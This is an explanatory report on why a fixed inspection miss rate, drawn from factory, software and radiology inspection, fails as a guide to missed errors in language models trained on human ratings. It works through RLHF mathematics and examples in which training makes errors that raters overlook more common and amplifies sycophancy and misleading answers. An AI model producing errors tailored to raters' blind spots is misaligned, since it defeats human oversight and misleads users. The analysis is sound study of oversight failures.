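# Why a stable inspection miss rate does not carry over to AI outputs optimized against human raters

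## Inspection, miss rates and training on human ratings

Quality inspectors examine products before they leave the producer and hold back the defective ones they find, but they miss some. If they miss a fairly steady share of defects, the producer can estimate how many reached customers from the number the inspectors caught. Developers of AI language models similarly have human raters read a model's answers and judge how good they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers also use those judgments to adjust the model so that it produces more of what raters approve. Factory inspectors have no such influence on the products they check. The question is whether a known miss rate can still be used to estimate missed defects after a model has been trained on its raters' judgments.

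### From defects caught to defects missed

Suppose a factory's inspectors miss 18% of defects, which is not far from what experiments on visual inspection have measured. They catch the other 82%, so the number caught fixes the number that got through:

$$\text{undetected} = \text{caught} \times \frac{0.18}{0.82}$$

Dividing the number of rejected defective parts by 0.82 gives the total number of defective parts, and multiplying that total by 0.18 gives the number that the inspectors passed. If they reject 410 defective parts in a month, there were about 500 in total, and about 90 of them went to customers. The method is appealing because nobody has to find those 90 parts to know roughly how many there are.

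For a general miss rate m, the multiplier is m / (1 − m), which rises faster than m. A miss rate of 20% means one undetected defect for every four caught, 50% means one for every one caught, and 80% means four for every one caught. An error in m therefore distorts the estimate of undetected defects more when m is high.

Software engineers reason the same way when they inspect code for defects. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) gives the example of an inspector who finds 15 defects and believes they are 75% of the total. That implies 5 of 20 defects remain in the document, and a team can use this estimate to decide whether to inspect again. *Defect Management in Development and Test* (Weller, 1999) instead starts from the usual effectiveness of a company's inspections. If they usually find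 50% of defects, as many defects go on to testing as the inspections found. Weller calls this a first-order approximation, to be adjusted for the product's history and the team's ability.

The number of defects caught depends both on how many exist and on how good the inspectors are, so it cannot by itself show how many were missed. Estimating the undetected defects requires a miss rate from another source, usually earlier inspections. In one of Weller's examples, a project expected its inspections to catch 60% of defects, and the data seemed to show 70%. Weller lists better inspection, a lower rate of new defects and an underestimate of the program's size as possible causes. A count of the finished code then came out 13% above the design estimate.

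### What the terms mean

The miss rate is the share of defects or errors that an inspector or rater passes as good. A false alarm is a good item that the inspector or rater rejects. An undetected error is a defect or wrong output that has passed as good, and undetected errors are counted in this report as a share of all items.

Measuring a miss rate requires ground truth, which is the best available verdict on whether each item is bad, reached by stronger means than the rater's. For AI outputs, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes ground truth as typically coming from experts with no time limit, often several working together. Such verdicts are too expensive to collect on a large scale, so everyday evaluation relies on individuals working under time pressure. A miss rate is relative to the ground truth used, so if the experts miss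 the same flaws as the raters, the measured rate will be too low.

Wen and colleagues use "human false positive rate" for what this account calls the miss rate, because to them a positive verdict means "this answer is correct". The term can mislead readers used to medical usage, in which a positive test means the test found the disease, so a false positive is a false alarm.

False alarms complicate the arithmetic whenever the producer counts rejected items without re-examining them. Take 1,000 parts of which 100 are defective, with inspectors who miss 18% of the defective parts and wrongly reject 3% of the good ones. They reject 82 bad parts and 27 good ones, 109 in all. Anyone who treats all 109 as caught defects will estimate 24 undetected defects where there are 18. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard remedy, for medical screening, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening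 test* (1978). If R is the share of items rejected, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate among good items, then the share of items that are really defective is

$$e = \frac{R - f}{1 - m - f}$$

In the example this gives (0.109 − 0.03) / 0.79, or 10%, the correct value. Undetected bad items then make up e × m, or 1.8%, of all items. The formula becomes unreliable as m + f approaches 1, because the inspectors then reject good and bad items almost equally often and their counts carry almost no information about e.

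*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In its example, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge would approve 60% of a model's answers if half were right, but only 84% if 90% were right. The raw approval score therefore overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. The formula corrects both distortions, provided that the judge's two error rates are accurate for the answers being tested.

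### A higher miss rate can go with fewer undetected errors

The miss rate is the share of a model's errors that raters miss, while undetected errors are measured as a share of all outputs, so either can rise without the other. The invented figures below are for two models whose raters never raise a false alarm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
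| Caught by raters | 82 | 11 |
| Undetected | 18 | 9 |
| Miss rate | 18% | 45% |
| Undetected, as a share of all outputs | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Undetected outputs estimated with an 18% miss rate | 18 | 2.4 |

Model B is the better product because it is wrong a fifth as often and half as many wrong outputs get past the raters, but its miss rate is two and a half times as high. Someone who applied model A's 18% miss rate to model B would expect two or three undetected errors, when there are nine. An old miss rate can therefore give a badly wrong estimate for a model that has improved. The argument about RLHF concerns the estimate in the last row and does not depend on training making models worse.

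### How training on ratings works

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what could come next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a standard recipe that begins with a model that merely continues text. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Here, "base model" means the model after this step and just before any training on ratings. (Lambert, like many others, reserves the term for the earlier, text-continuing model.) RLHF then proceeds as follows.

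1. The model produces two or more answers to each of a large collection of prompts, that is, questions or instructions.
2. Raters judge the answers. In a common layout, Lambert explains, a rater sees two answers side by side and marks a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Raters can also score answers singly, but developers mostly train on comparisons.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. It takes any prompt and answer and returns one number, high for answers of the kind that raters preferred.
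4. The original model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the original model's internal settings so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This step repeats many times.
5. A penalty holds the model near its starting point throughout. Without it, the model could drift toward odd text that happens to score well.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer that training generates. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later models, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the final stage, according to Lambert.

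The last two steps amount to one objective. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, r for the reward model's score, π for the model in training and π₀ for the base model. Training then looks for the π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. The right-hand term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of the score relative to the divergence. It represents optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training favors highly rated outputs over what the base model would produce. The model hardly changes when β is near zero, and moves further from the base model to raise its score as β grows. Lambert's formula uses β for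 the weight of the divergence penalty, so his β is the inverse of this one.

The objective has no term for correctness, so correctness affects training only to the extent that raters recognize correct answers and prefer them. Lambert points out that even the winning answer need not be correct, since raters only have to prefer it to the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

Wen and colleagues distinguish what the developers want (such as a correct answer), what a hurried rater approves, and what the reward model scores highly. The rater may misjudge the answer, and the reward model may mispredict the rater. The first failure does more harm, because an answer that exploits a weakness of the raters gets past both the reward model and the person reading it. If an answer exploits only a quirk of the reward model, a person who reads it can still see that it is bad and reject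 it.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. In mathematics and programming, much of the training uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the final result matches a known solution. The discussion below applies to the part of training that uses human approval as the reward.

### The argument in four premises

The same kind of rating is often used for both training and quality checks. Lambert notes that companies show users two answers and ask which is better, and that depending on the company, the votes may be used to train the next model or only to compare models. Wen and colleagues observe that judgments by time-limited raters remain a common way to evaluate models, for lack of alternatives. This overlap matters even if different people rate at each stage, as long as the evaluators tend to overlook what the training raters overlooked.

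A developer in this position might estimate missed errors the way the factory does. If raters missed 18% of errors when last measured and have now flagged 82, the developer would infer that they missed about 18 others. The argument against this inference has four premises.

1. In a factory, defects do not depend on the inspector. A casting cracks or does not crack regardless of who stands at the end of the line and what that person tends to overlook.
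2. Training on ratings makes a model's outputs depend on the rater. It lowers the probability of answers that raters would reject and raises the probability of answers they would approve, whatever the reason for the approval.
3. Raters miss some kinds of error repeatedly. Some misses are random slips, which could befall any error and do not recur predictably. Others come from a blind spot, a kind of error that a rater, or most raters, pass again and again.
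4. The model can produce errors of those kinds. A blind spot has no effect on a model whose answers never fall into it.

If all four hold, a miss rate measured earlier, or on the outputs of some other model, cannot be applied to the trained model.

A miss rate is an average over all the errors present in the work being checked, some easy to see and some hard. In the factory, the mix of defects does not tend to shift toward the hard ones, so last year's miss rate is a fair guide to this year's. Training on human ratings does shift the mix, because errors that raters catch receive low scores and become rarer, while errors they tend to miss are not penalized. The miss rate can therefore rise even if raters still catch each kind of error as often as before.

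The statistical methods for correcting AI judges need the same stability. Lee and colleagues allow the share of correct answers to differ between the answers used to measure the judge and the answers under test, but they require the judge's two error rates to stay the same. They defend this requirement on the ground that evaluators use the same judge with the same instructions both times. That defense addresses changes in the judge but not changes that make errors in the answers harder to spot, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as an answer's length or style may sway a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, says that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model is justified only if those rates are effectively the same for both models. This condition also applies when the two models are the same model before and after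 RLHF.

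## Why a factory inspector's miss rate stays roughly constant

The first premise, that defects in a factory do not depend on the inspector, is mostly right. But inspectors are less consistent than it might suggest, and if a factory changes its process in response to inspection results, its miss rate can rise sharply even when the inspectors see as well as before.

### How much inspectors miss

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) describes a study at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, in which 82 inspectors checked 140 weapon parts for eight different defects. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a miss rate of 15%, but also 35% of the good ones. See puts the industry average at 80% of defects caught, so these inspectors missed slightly fewer than usual, but they rejected an unusual number of good parts to do it. An inspector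 who rejects doubtful parts will tend to miss fewer defects than one who accepts them, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Other measurements are similar. In a 1969 experiment with a complex product, 30% of the items were defective and inspectors missed 15% of the defects. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues (2017), gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks, and one in a thousand as the best people manage on very simple ones.

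Aircraft inspectors search a large, cluttered structure. For its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had twelve airline inspectors each spend two days inspecting a retired Boeing 737. In one task, eleven of them checked 98 tie-clips, small fittings inside the top of the fuselage, of which 24 had cracks that an electrical test had confirmed. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips, and on average they missed 30%. On a set of test panels with 117 cracks running out from under rivet heads, the twelve inspectors reported between 22 and 77. Doing well on the clips did not predict doing well on the panels. The FAA adds that many of the cracks on the aircraft were smaller than the size airlines count on finding, so these rates are weak evidence of whether airliners are safe.

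Each of these studies measured miss rates at a single point in time. Together they show that people miss a substantial share of defects, and that the share depends on who is looking and for what. They cannot show that one factory's rate holds steady from year to year, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides on the Sandia project, reviews inspection research going back to the 1950s and lists among its findings that defect detection is not stable over time. The case for a roughly constant rate therefore rests more on what makes up an overall miss rate than on measurement.

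### What the overall rate averages over

Some defects are much easier to find than others. In See's preliminary results, inspectors' accuracy ran from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others. On the Boeing 737, all twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two. Only three reported a clearly visible crack, three-quarters of an inch long, about five inches above the break. (At least one of the others had moved on because the whole frame would need repair anyway.)

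The overall miss rate m is an average over these kinds of defect, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$m = \sum_k s_k \, m_k$$

Here s_k is the share of all defects that are of kind k, and m_k is the share of kind-k defects that inspectors miss. The overall miss rate stays constant as long as every s_k and m_k stays constant.

Suppose a factory produces 1,000 defects a month. Of these, 900 are visible, such as scratches, and inspectors miss 10% of them. The other 100 are subtle, such as hairline cracks, and inspectors miss 90% of them. On average, they miss 180 defects a month, 90 of each kind, for a miss rate of 18%. The rate varies a little by chance. If each defect is missed or caught independently of the others, the standard deviation is between 9 and 10 misses, so the rate falls between 17% and 19% in about two months out of three.

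Each month, this factory produces 900 visible defects, each with a 10% chance of escaping inspection, and 100 subtle ones, each with a 90% chance, so the average miss rate is 18%. The average stays the same because the same tools, materials and handling produce the same mix of defects every month.

Subtle defects are a tenth of the defects the factory makes but half of those that reach its customers, so customers' complaints give a skewed picture of what goes wrong on the production line. Inspection does not change the mix of defects the factory makes, because the parts that slip through are not used as patterns for the next batch. The FAA similarly describes the flaws on its test aircraft as products of stress and use.

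The formula can also be used to divide the objections into two groups, since the overall miss rate can change in two ways. Inspectors can get better or worse at spotting a given kind of defect, or the mix of defects can change.

### When inspectors get worse

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs in experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of everything the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, in which half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the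 same cancers in the test session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the test session.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since the readers knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people should, if anything, try harder with patients they believe are real. In laboratory searches that vary only how often a target appears, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

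A hospital that relied on the 12% figure would badly underestimate its misses. Its radiologists would catch 70 of every 100 cancers, and the hospital would infer that they had missed 9 or 10 instead of 30. A factory makes the same mistake if it measures its inspectors on a test batch full of defects and applies the result to a line where defects are rare. The 1969 figure of 15% may not apply to most factories for this reason, because few have lines where three items in ten are defective.

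Rare defects do not make a miss rate drift, however, if they stay equally rare. Inspectors who see one defective part in a hundred, month after month, may miss a larger share of defects than they would in a test, but that share should stay about the same. The factory has to measure the miss rate under the conditions in which it will use the figure. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), Deming gave the general rule that every inspection result depends on the conditions that produced it, so a record of those conditions matters as much as the result.

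Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarizes the usual account, in which people who seldom find a target become more reluctant to report one and stop searching sooner, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) points to boredom instead. The researchers had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for others, and after a quarter of the trials the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of their analyses.

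The remedies researchers have tried also aim to change how the searcher behaves. In laboratory studies for a thesis on industrial inspection, Embrey (1976) found that people could adjust how readily they reported a defect when defects became more or less common, provided they received feedback or advance warning. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known targets to a search task and gave feedback after each one, and people then found more of the real targets. Airport software similarly projects a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener it was a test. A factory could likewise plant known defects on its line and use them to measure its miss rate. But in Becker and colleagues' experiments the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planting scratches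 might do little to help inspectors find hairline cracks.

See and colleagues report that time pressure and long shifts also lower the quality of inspection, and cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous work. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a 2012 case in which analysts at the Shearon Harris plant overlooked a flaw that was present in their recorded data. The US nuclear regulator's inspectors later noted cramped quarters, noise, distraction and long hours as possible contributors.

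A second case in the same report looks more like a blind spot than a slip. At the Palisades plant, a crack grew for 12 years in a tube that passes through the lid of the reactor vessel. Examiners saw signs of it but explained them away because they did not believe cracks could start on the inside of the tube. Their training had concentrated on flaws that start on the outside. Their mistake let the crack grow, but corrosion caused it and would have done so whatever they believed.

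A tired inspector misses more cracks, but the inspector's fatigue does not change the cracks. In the mammography study, the same 50 cancers appeared in both conditions, so differences between tumors cannot explain why radiologists missed more of them in one condition. Tired and alert hours also recur every week, so much of the variation between them averages out in a monthly figure. After a lasting change, such as a faster line or longer shifts, the factory has to measure its miss rate again, but it can still expect the rate to stay roughly constant between such changes.

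### When engineers remove the visible defects

The premise that the mix of defects does not depend on the inspector is less accurate for factories that use inspections to improve production. Inspectors there hold back bad parts and also tell engineers what is going wrong, and the engineers fix it. Since the engineers hear mostly about the defects that inspectors catch, they mostly remove visible kinds of defects, which makes the mix depend on the inspector.

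Suppose the engineers in the example eliminate 90% of the visible defects and none of the subtle ones, while the inspectors work exactly as before.

| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible defects made | 900 | 90 |
| Subtle defects made | 100 | 100 |
| Visible defects missed | 90 | 9 |
| Subtle defects missed | 90 | 90 |
| Total missed | 180 | 99 |
| Miss rate | 18% | 52% |
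| Total caught | 820 | 91 |
| Misses estimated from the number caught, at 18% | 180 | 20 |

The miss rate has almost tripled, even though the inspectors still spot each kind of defect as well as before and far fewer defects reach customers. A manager who still applied the 18% rate to the 91 defects caught would estimate about 20 misses, but there were 99.

With v visible defects remaining, the miss rate is

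$$m = \frac{0.1\,v + 90}{v + 100}$$

As v falls to zero, the miss rate climbs to 90% and the number of misses falls to 90. Each visible defect that the engineers eliminate slightly improves the product but also slightly raises the miss rate. We can call this effect depletion, since the rate rises only because the easy defects have run out.

Depletion can also make inspectors worse, because the prevalence effect applies to particular kinds of target as well as to targets in general. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people missed more of whichever kind of target was relatively rare, even when the overall rate of targets stayed the same. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* found that people were very poor at detecting the rarest items across millions of searches in a smartphone app about airport screening. So the separate miss rates in the formula depend partly on the shares.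 If scarcity led the inspectors in the example to miss 20% of the remaining visible defects instead of 10%, total misses would be 108 and the miss rate 57%. But only 190 defects remain, so even inspectors who caught nothing would let through barely more than the 180 that escaped before the fixes. See and colleagues note that in modern production with about one defect per million items, human detection becomes ineffective, and manufacturers instead watch for signs that the process has shifted.

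A factory can protect its estimate against depletion by counting each kind of defect separately. Suppose that after the fixes, inspectors catch 81 visible defects and 10 subtle ones. If they miss 10% of visible defects and 90% of subtle ones, they have missed 9 visible and 90 subtle defects, which gives the correct total of 99. The estimate for subtle defects is fragile, because each one caught represents nine missed. If the inspectors had caught 13 instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance, the factory would have estimated 117 subtle misses. The method also requires someone to have recognized the subtle kind and measured how often inspectors miss it. If inspectors had never caught a hairline crack, the factory would have no count to scale up and might not know it had a problem with cracks.

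Software testers have known about depletion for decades. In *Software Testing Techniques* (second edition, 1990), Boris Beizer called it the pesticide paradox, meaning that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method cannot deal with. His corollary is that test suites wear out. Programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits and make fewer bugs of those kinds. The tests can still catch the bugs they always caught, but they lose their value as those bugs become less common, and better feedback makes this happen faster. Beizer warns that a company may then ship what it believes to be its best-tested release and see it fail worse than any earlier one.

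Bugs that survive a test were in the program all along, and they make up a larger share of what is left because developers have fixed the others. The name "pesticide paradox" suggests a stronger effect than this, since insects that survive a pesticide breed and can leave a field with more resistant insects than it had before the spraying. Beizer does describe a source of new and harder bugs, but he attributes them to ambition. Once software improves, developers make it more complex, up to the limit of what they can manage. The added complexity brings subtle bugs, and would do so whether or not the old tests could catch them.

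In a factory that acts on its inspection reports, the defects do depend on the inspector, so the premise as first stated is too strong. A narrower premise still holds, that nothing in the factory makes subtle defects more common because inspectors pass them. Even this could fail if workers earned a bonus for every part that passed, since hiding a crack would then earn the same bonus as preventing one. Without such an incentive, the miss rate is stable as long as the mix of defects is. If engineers remove visible defects, the miss rate rises, but the number of subtle defects stays at 100. Training a model on its raters' approval, by contrast, can increase the number of hidden errors.

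## What happens to the miss rate when approval is the training target

The second premise of the argument about RLHF is that training on ratings makes a model's errors depend on the rater. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a dialogue about the dangers of advanced AI, Eli Tyre calls this adverse selection because training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss. John Wentworth agrees and considers the problem lethal. The selection requires only that raters' mistakes follow a pattern, so it can happen even when the model is weak and has no intention to deceive.

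Tyre also raises the objection that raters often approve answers because the answers are good, so RLHF reinforces both looking good and being good. Training on ratings therefore fixes some problems and hides others. We cannot determine from the verbal argument which effect is larger, because that depends on how strongly training optimizes for approval and how raters treat each kind of answer.

Wentworth adds that ratings can be a little off without doing harm, as long as they are roughly right everywhere. An average miss rate cannot show whether they are, because it can be low even when raters nearly always pass a rare kind of error.

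### The model that training aims for

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀. Suppose that an answer's score r is simply its approval, meaning the probability that a rater would approve it. Suppose also that raters' habits never change, and that training can set the probability of every answer freely. The best possible model is then

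$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by e raised to the power β × approval. It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of an answer with 90% approval relative to one with 10% approval by e⁴, or about 55. It doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with the same approval, even if one is right and the other wrong.

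*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that this is the only optimum. Solving the formula above for r and substituting the result into the training objective gives, for any model π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

Only the second term on the right depends on π. It lowers the total unless π is identical to π_β, so π_β gives a higher total than any other model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this reweighting as an idealized form of the reinforcement learning that developers use.

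### Why the miss rate rises

The miss rate is the average approval of the model's errors. With a(y) for the approval of answer y, the miss rate after training is

$$m(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{errors}} \pi_0(y)\, a(y)\, e^{\beta a(y)}}{\sum_{\text{errors}} \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta a(y)}}$$

Z appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, so correct answers have no influence on the miss rate. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average of a² among errors minus the square of the average of a, which is the variance of approval:

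$$\frac{dm}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{errors}}(a)$$

A variance is never negative, so the miss rate never falls as optimization pressure grows. It stays the same only if all errors are equally visible to the rater, and it rises fastest when easily caught and easily missed errors are both common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule that the average of any feature of the answers changes with β at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Here the feature is approval itself, measured among errors only.

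The result holds for one prompt at a time, or for many prompts with the same mix of answers. When the mix differs between prompts, the overall miss rate can fall. Suppose that on half of its prompts, a model always gives an obvious error, which raters approve 10% of the time. On the other half, it gives a correct answer half the time, which raters always approve, and otherwise makes an error that they approve 90% of the time. Training can't reduce the obvious errors, because the model has no other answer to give on those prompts. At β = 5, it cuts the error rate on the other half from 50% to 38%, and the overall miss rate falls from 37% to 32%. A model that keeps making obvious errors on questions beyond its ability could show this pattern.

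### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a base model's answers are correct, and raters approve 95% of those. Another 36% have visible errors, which raters approve 10% of the time. The last 4% have hidden errors, which raters approve 90% of the time. The miss rate is 18%, as in the factory example. The table shows the formula's results as β rises. Every column except the last is a share of all outputs.

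| β | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Undetected errors | Undetected errors estimated at the old 18% | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 75.8% | 19.4% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 38% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.27% | 79% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.09% | 90% |

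Training improves this model. By β = 5, errors have dropped from 40% of outputs to 5.7%, and undetected errors from 7.2% to 4.5%. But the miss rate has risen from 18% to 79%. Raters now catch errors in only 1.2% of outputs. A developer who used the old miss rate to estimate undetected errors from that figure would expect them in 0.27% of outputs, about one-seventeenth of the true rate.

That estimate assumes that someone re-examines the rejected answers and sets aside the correct ones. A developer who skipped this step could use Rogan and Gladen's correction for false alarms, but that correction also relies on the old miss rate. At β = 5, raters reject 5.9% of outputs, and most of those are correct answers. The correction then gives an estimated error rate of 1.2%, while the true rate is 5.7%.

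Most of the rise in the miss rate occurs because training removes visible errors, as in the factory. If training had cut visible errors to 0.8% of outputs and left hidden errors at 4%, the miss rate would have reached 77%. But hidden errors also become more common here, which does not happen when engineers fix only scratches and leave hairline cracks alone. An answer's probability rises with β as long as its approval is above the model's current average. The base model's average approval is 64%, so hidden errors, which have 90% approval, at first become more common along with correct answers. Hidden errors peak at 5.2% of outputs near β = 2.7, where average approval reaches 90%. After that, correct answers replace them, and they would disappear as β increased without limit.

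### When raters prefer hidden errors to correct answers

Now suppose that raters approve only 80% of correct answers and 95% of hidden errors, with everything else as before. The base model's undetected errors are 7.4% of outputs, and its miss rate is 18.5%. At β = 5, the formula gives 86.3% correct answers, 1.6% visible errors and 12.2% hidden errors. Training has reduced total errors from 40% of outputs to 13.7%, but it has raised undetected errors from 7.4% to 11.7%.

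The two cases differ in whether raters approve correct answers or hidden errors more often. In the first, the approval rate is 5 points higher for correct answers, so hidden errors become steadily rarer relative to correct answers as the optimization pressure β increases. In the second, the approval rate is 15 points higher for hidden errors, so the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers grows by a factor of e^(0.15β). That factor is about 2 at β = 5 and 20 at β = 20, where hidden errors make up 57% of outputs. Their share approaches 100% as β increases without limit.

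This ordering determines the end result of training, but undetected errors can rise for a while even when raters favor correct answers. If raters in the first example had rejected every visible error, undetected errors would have started at 3.6% of outputs and reached 4.4% at β = 5. Hidden errors become more common at first as long as raters approve them more often than the model's average answer, and that average includes many bad answers.

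*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about training on unreliable checks. It compares training to natural selection, in which answers with above-average reward become more common. The outcome depends on Youden's index J, the share of correct answers that the checker approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. Errors die out if J is positive, with the checker's mistakes only slowing the process, but take over if J is negative. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python programs and artificially corrupted its rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

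Their model gives all wrong answers the same chance of approval. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, likewise derives the role of J by assuming that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Under this assumption, all errors are equally likely to be caught, so the variance among them is zero and the miss rate stays constant. Rad and colleagues do note that a checker's error rates may drift in practice, in which case J gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

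When some errors are more visible than others, training lowers J. In the second example, J starts at 61.5 points, the gap between 80% and 18.5%. As the visible errors disappear, the miss rate climbs toward 95%, passing 80% at about β = 4.4. J then turns negative, and the total number of errors, which had been falling, begins to rise. In the first example, the miss rate cannexceed 90%, so J never drops below 5 points. A developer who measured J only before training would have found it positive in both examples.

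An experiment with automatic rewards also suggests that the size of a blind spot matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers that fit a chosen pattern. With one pattern, rewarding every matching answer made training collapse, and rewarding 80% of them substantially delayed training. When they rewarded only half, the model no longer exploited the pattern and learned almost as well as with perfect rewards.

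*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people and reward models preferred a convincing answer that echoed the user's views over a correct one in a non-negligible share of cases. The second example is therefore realistic for some prompts, though this finding does not show how many.

### From biased raters to a biased model

Shapira and colleagues work this mechanism out for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the exact change in how often the ideal trained model endorses the belief:

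$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

Sycophancy increases when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. The right-hand side depends only on the base model and the reward, so a developer could in principle predict the direction of the change before training by sampling answers from the base model and scoring them.

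When β is small, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. A large β can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores. A few corrections that score extremely well can then outweigh many agreeing answers that score slightly better than the typical correction. A small amount of training may therefore increase sycophancy where a large amount would reduce it, or the other way round.

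The size of the change also depends on how often the base model endorses the false belief. If it does so with probability p, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), so training amplifies the belief very little when p is near zero. This formalizes the fourth premise of the argument about RLHF.

#### Selecting the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model at all. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. The change in how often the chosen answer endorses the false belief is then

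$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

As N grows, the power N − 1 puts more weight on answers near the top of the ranking, so N plays much the same role as β. This formula describes the selection exactly, while the training formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches.

Best-of-N selection depends only on rank, so it sharpens the contrast between the two worked examples. Suppose each kind of answer scores exactly its approval rate and N is 4. In the first example, correct answers rank highest, so the user receives an error only if all four answers are wrong. Undetected errors fall from 7.2% to about 1% of outputs, but the miss rate still rises from 18% to 38%. In the second example, the user receives a hidden error if any of the four answers has one, and undetected errors rise from 7.4% to 14.5% of outputs.

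#### How the bias enters the reward

In practice the reward model learns from comparisons between answers. Developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability P that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$r_1 - r_0 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the first answer winning. It is zero when raters like both answers equally and positive when they prefer the first. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the endorsing answer wins over all pairs in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters and there is unlimited data, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups of answers. A positive average then means light training will make the AI more sycophantic. If Bradley–Terry fits imperfectly,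 this holds only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

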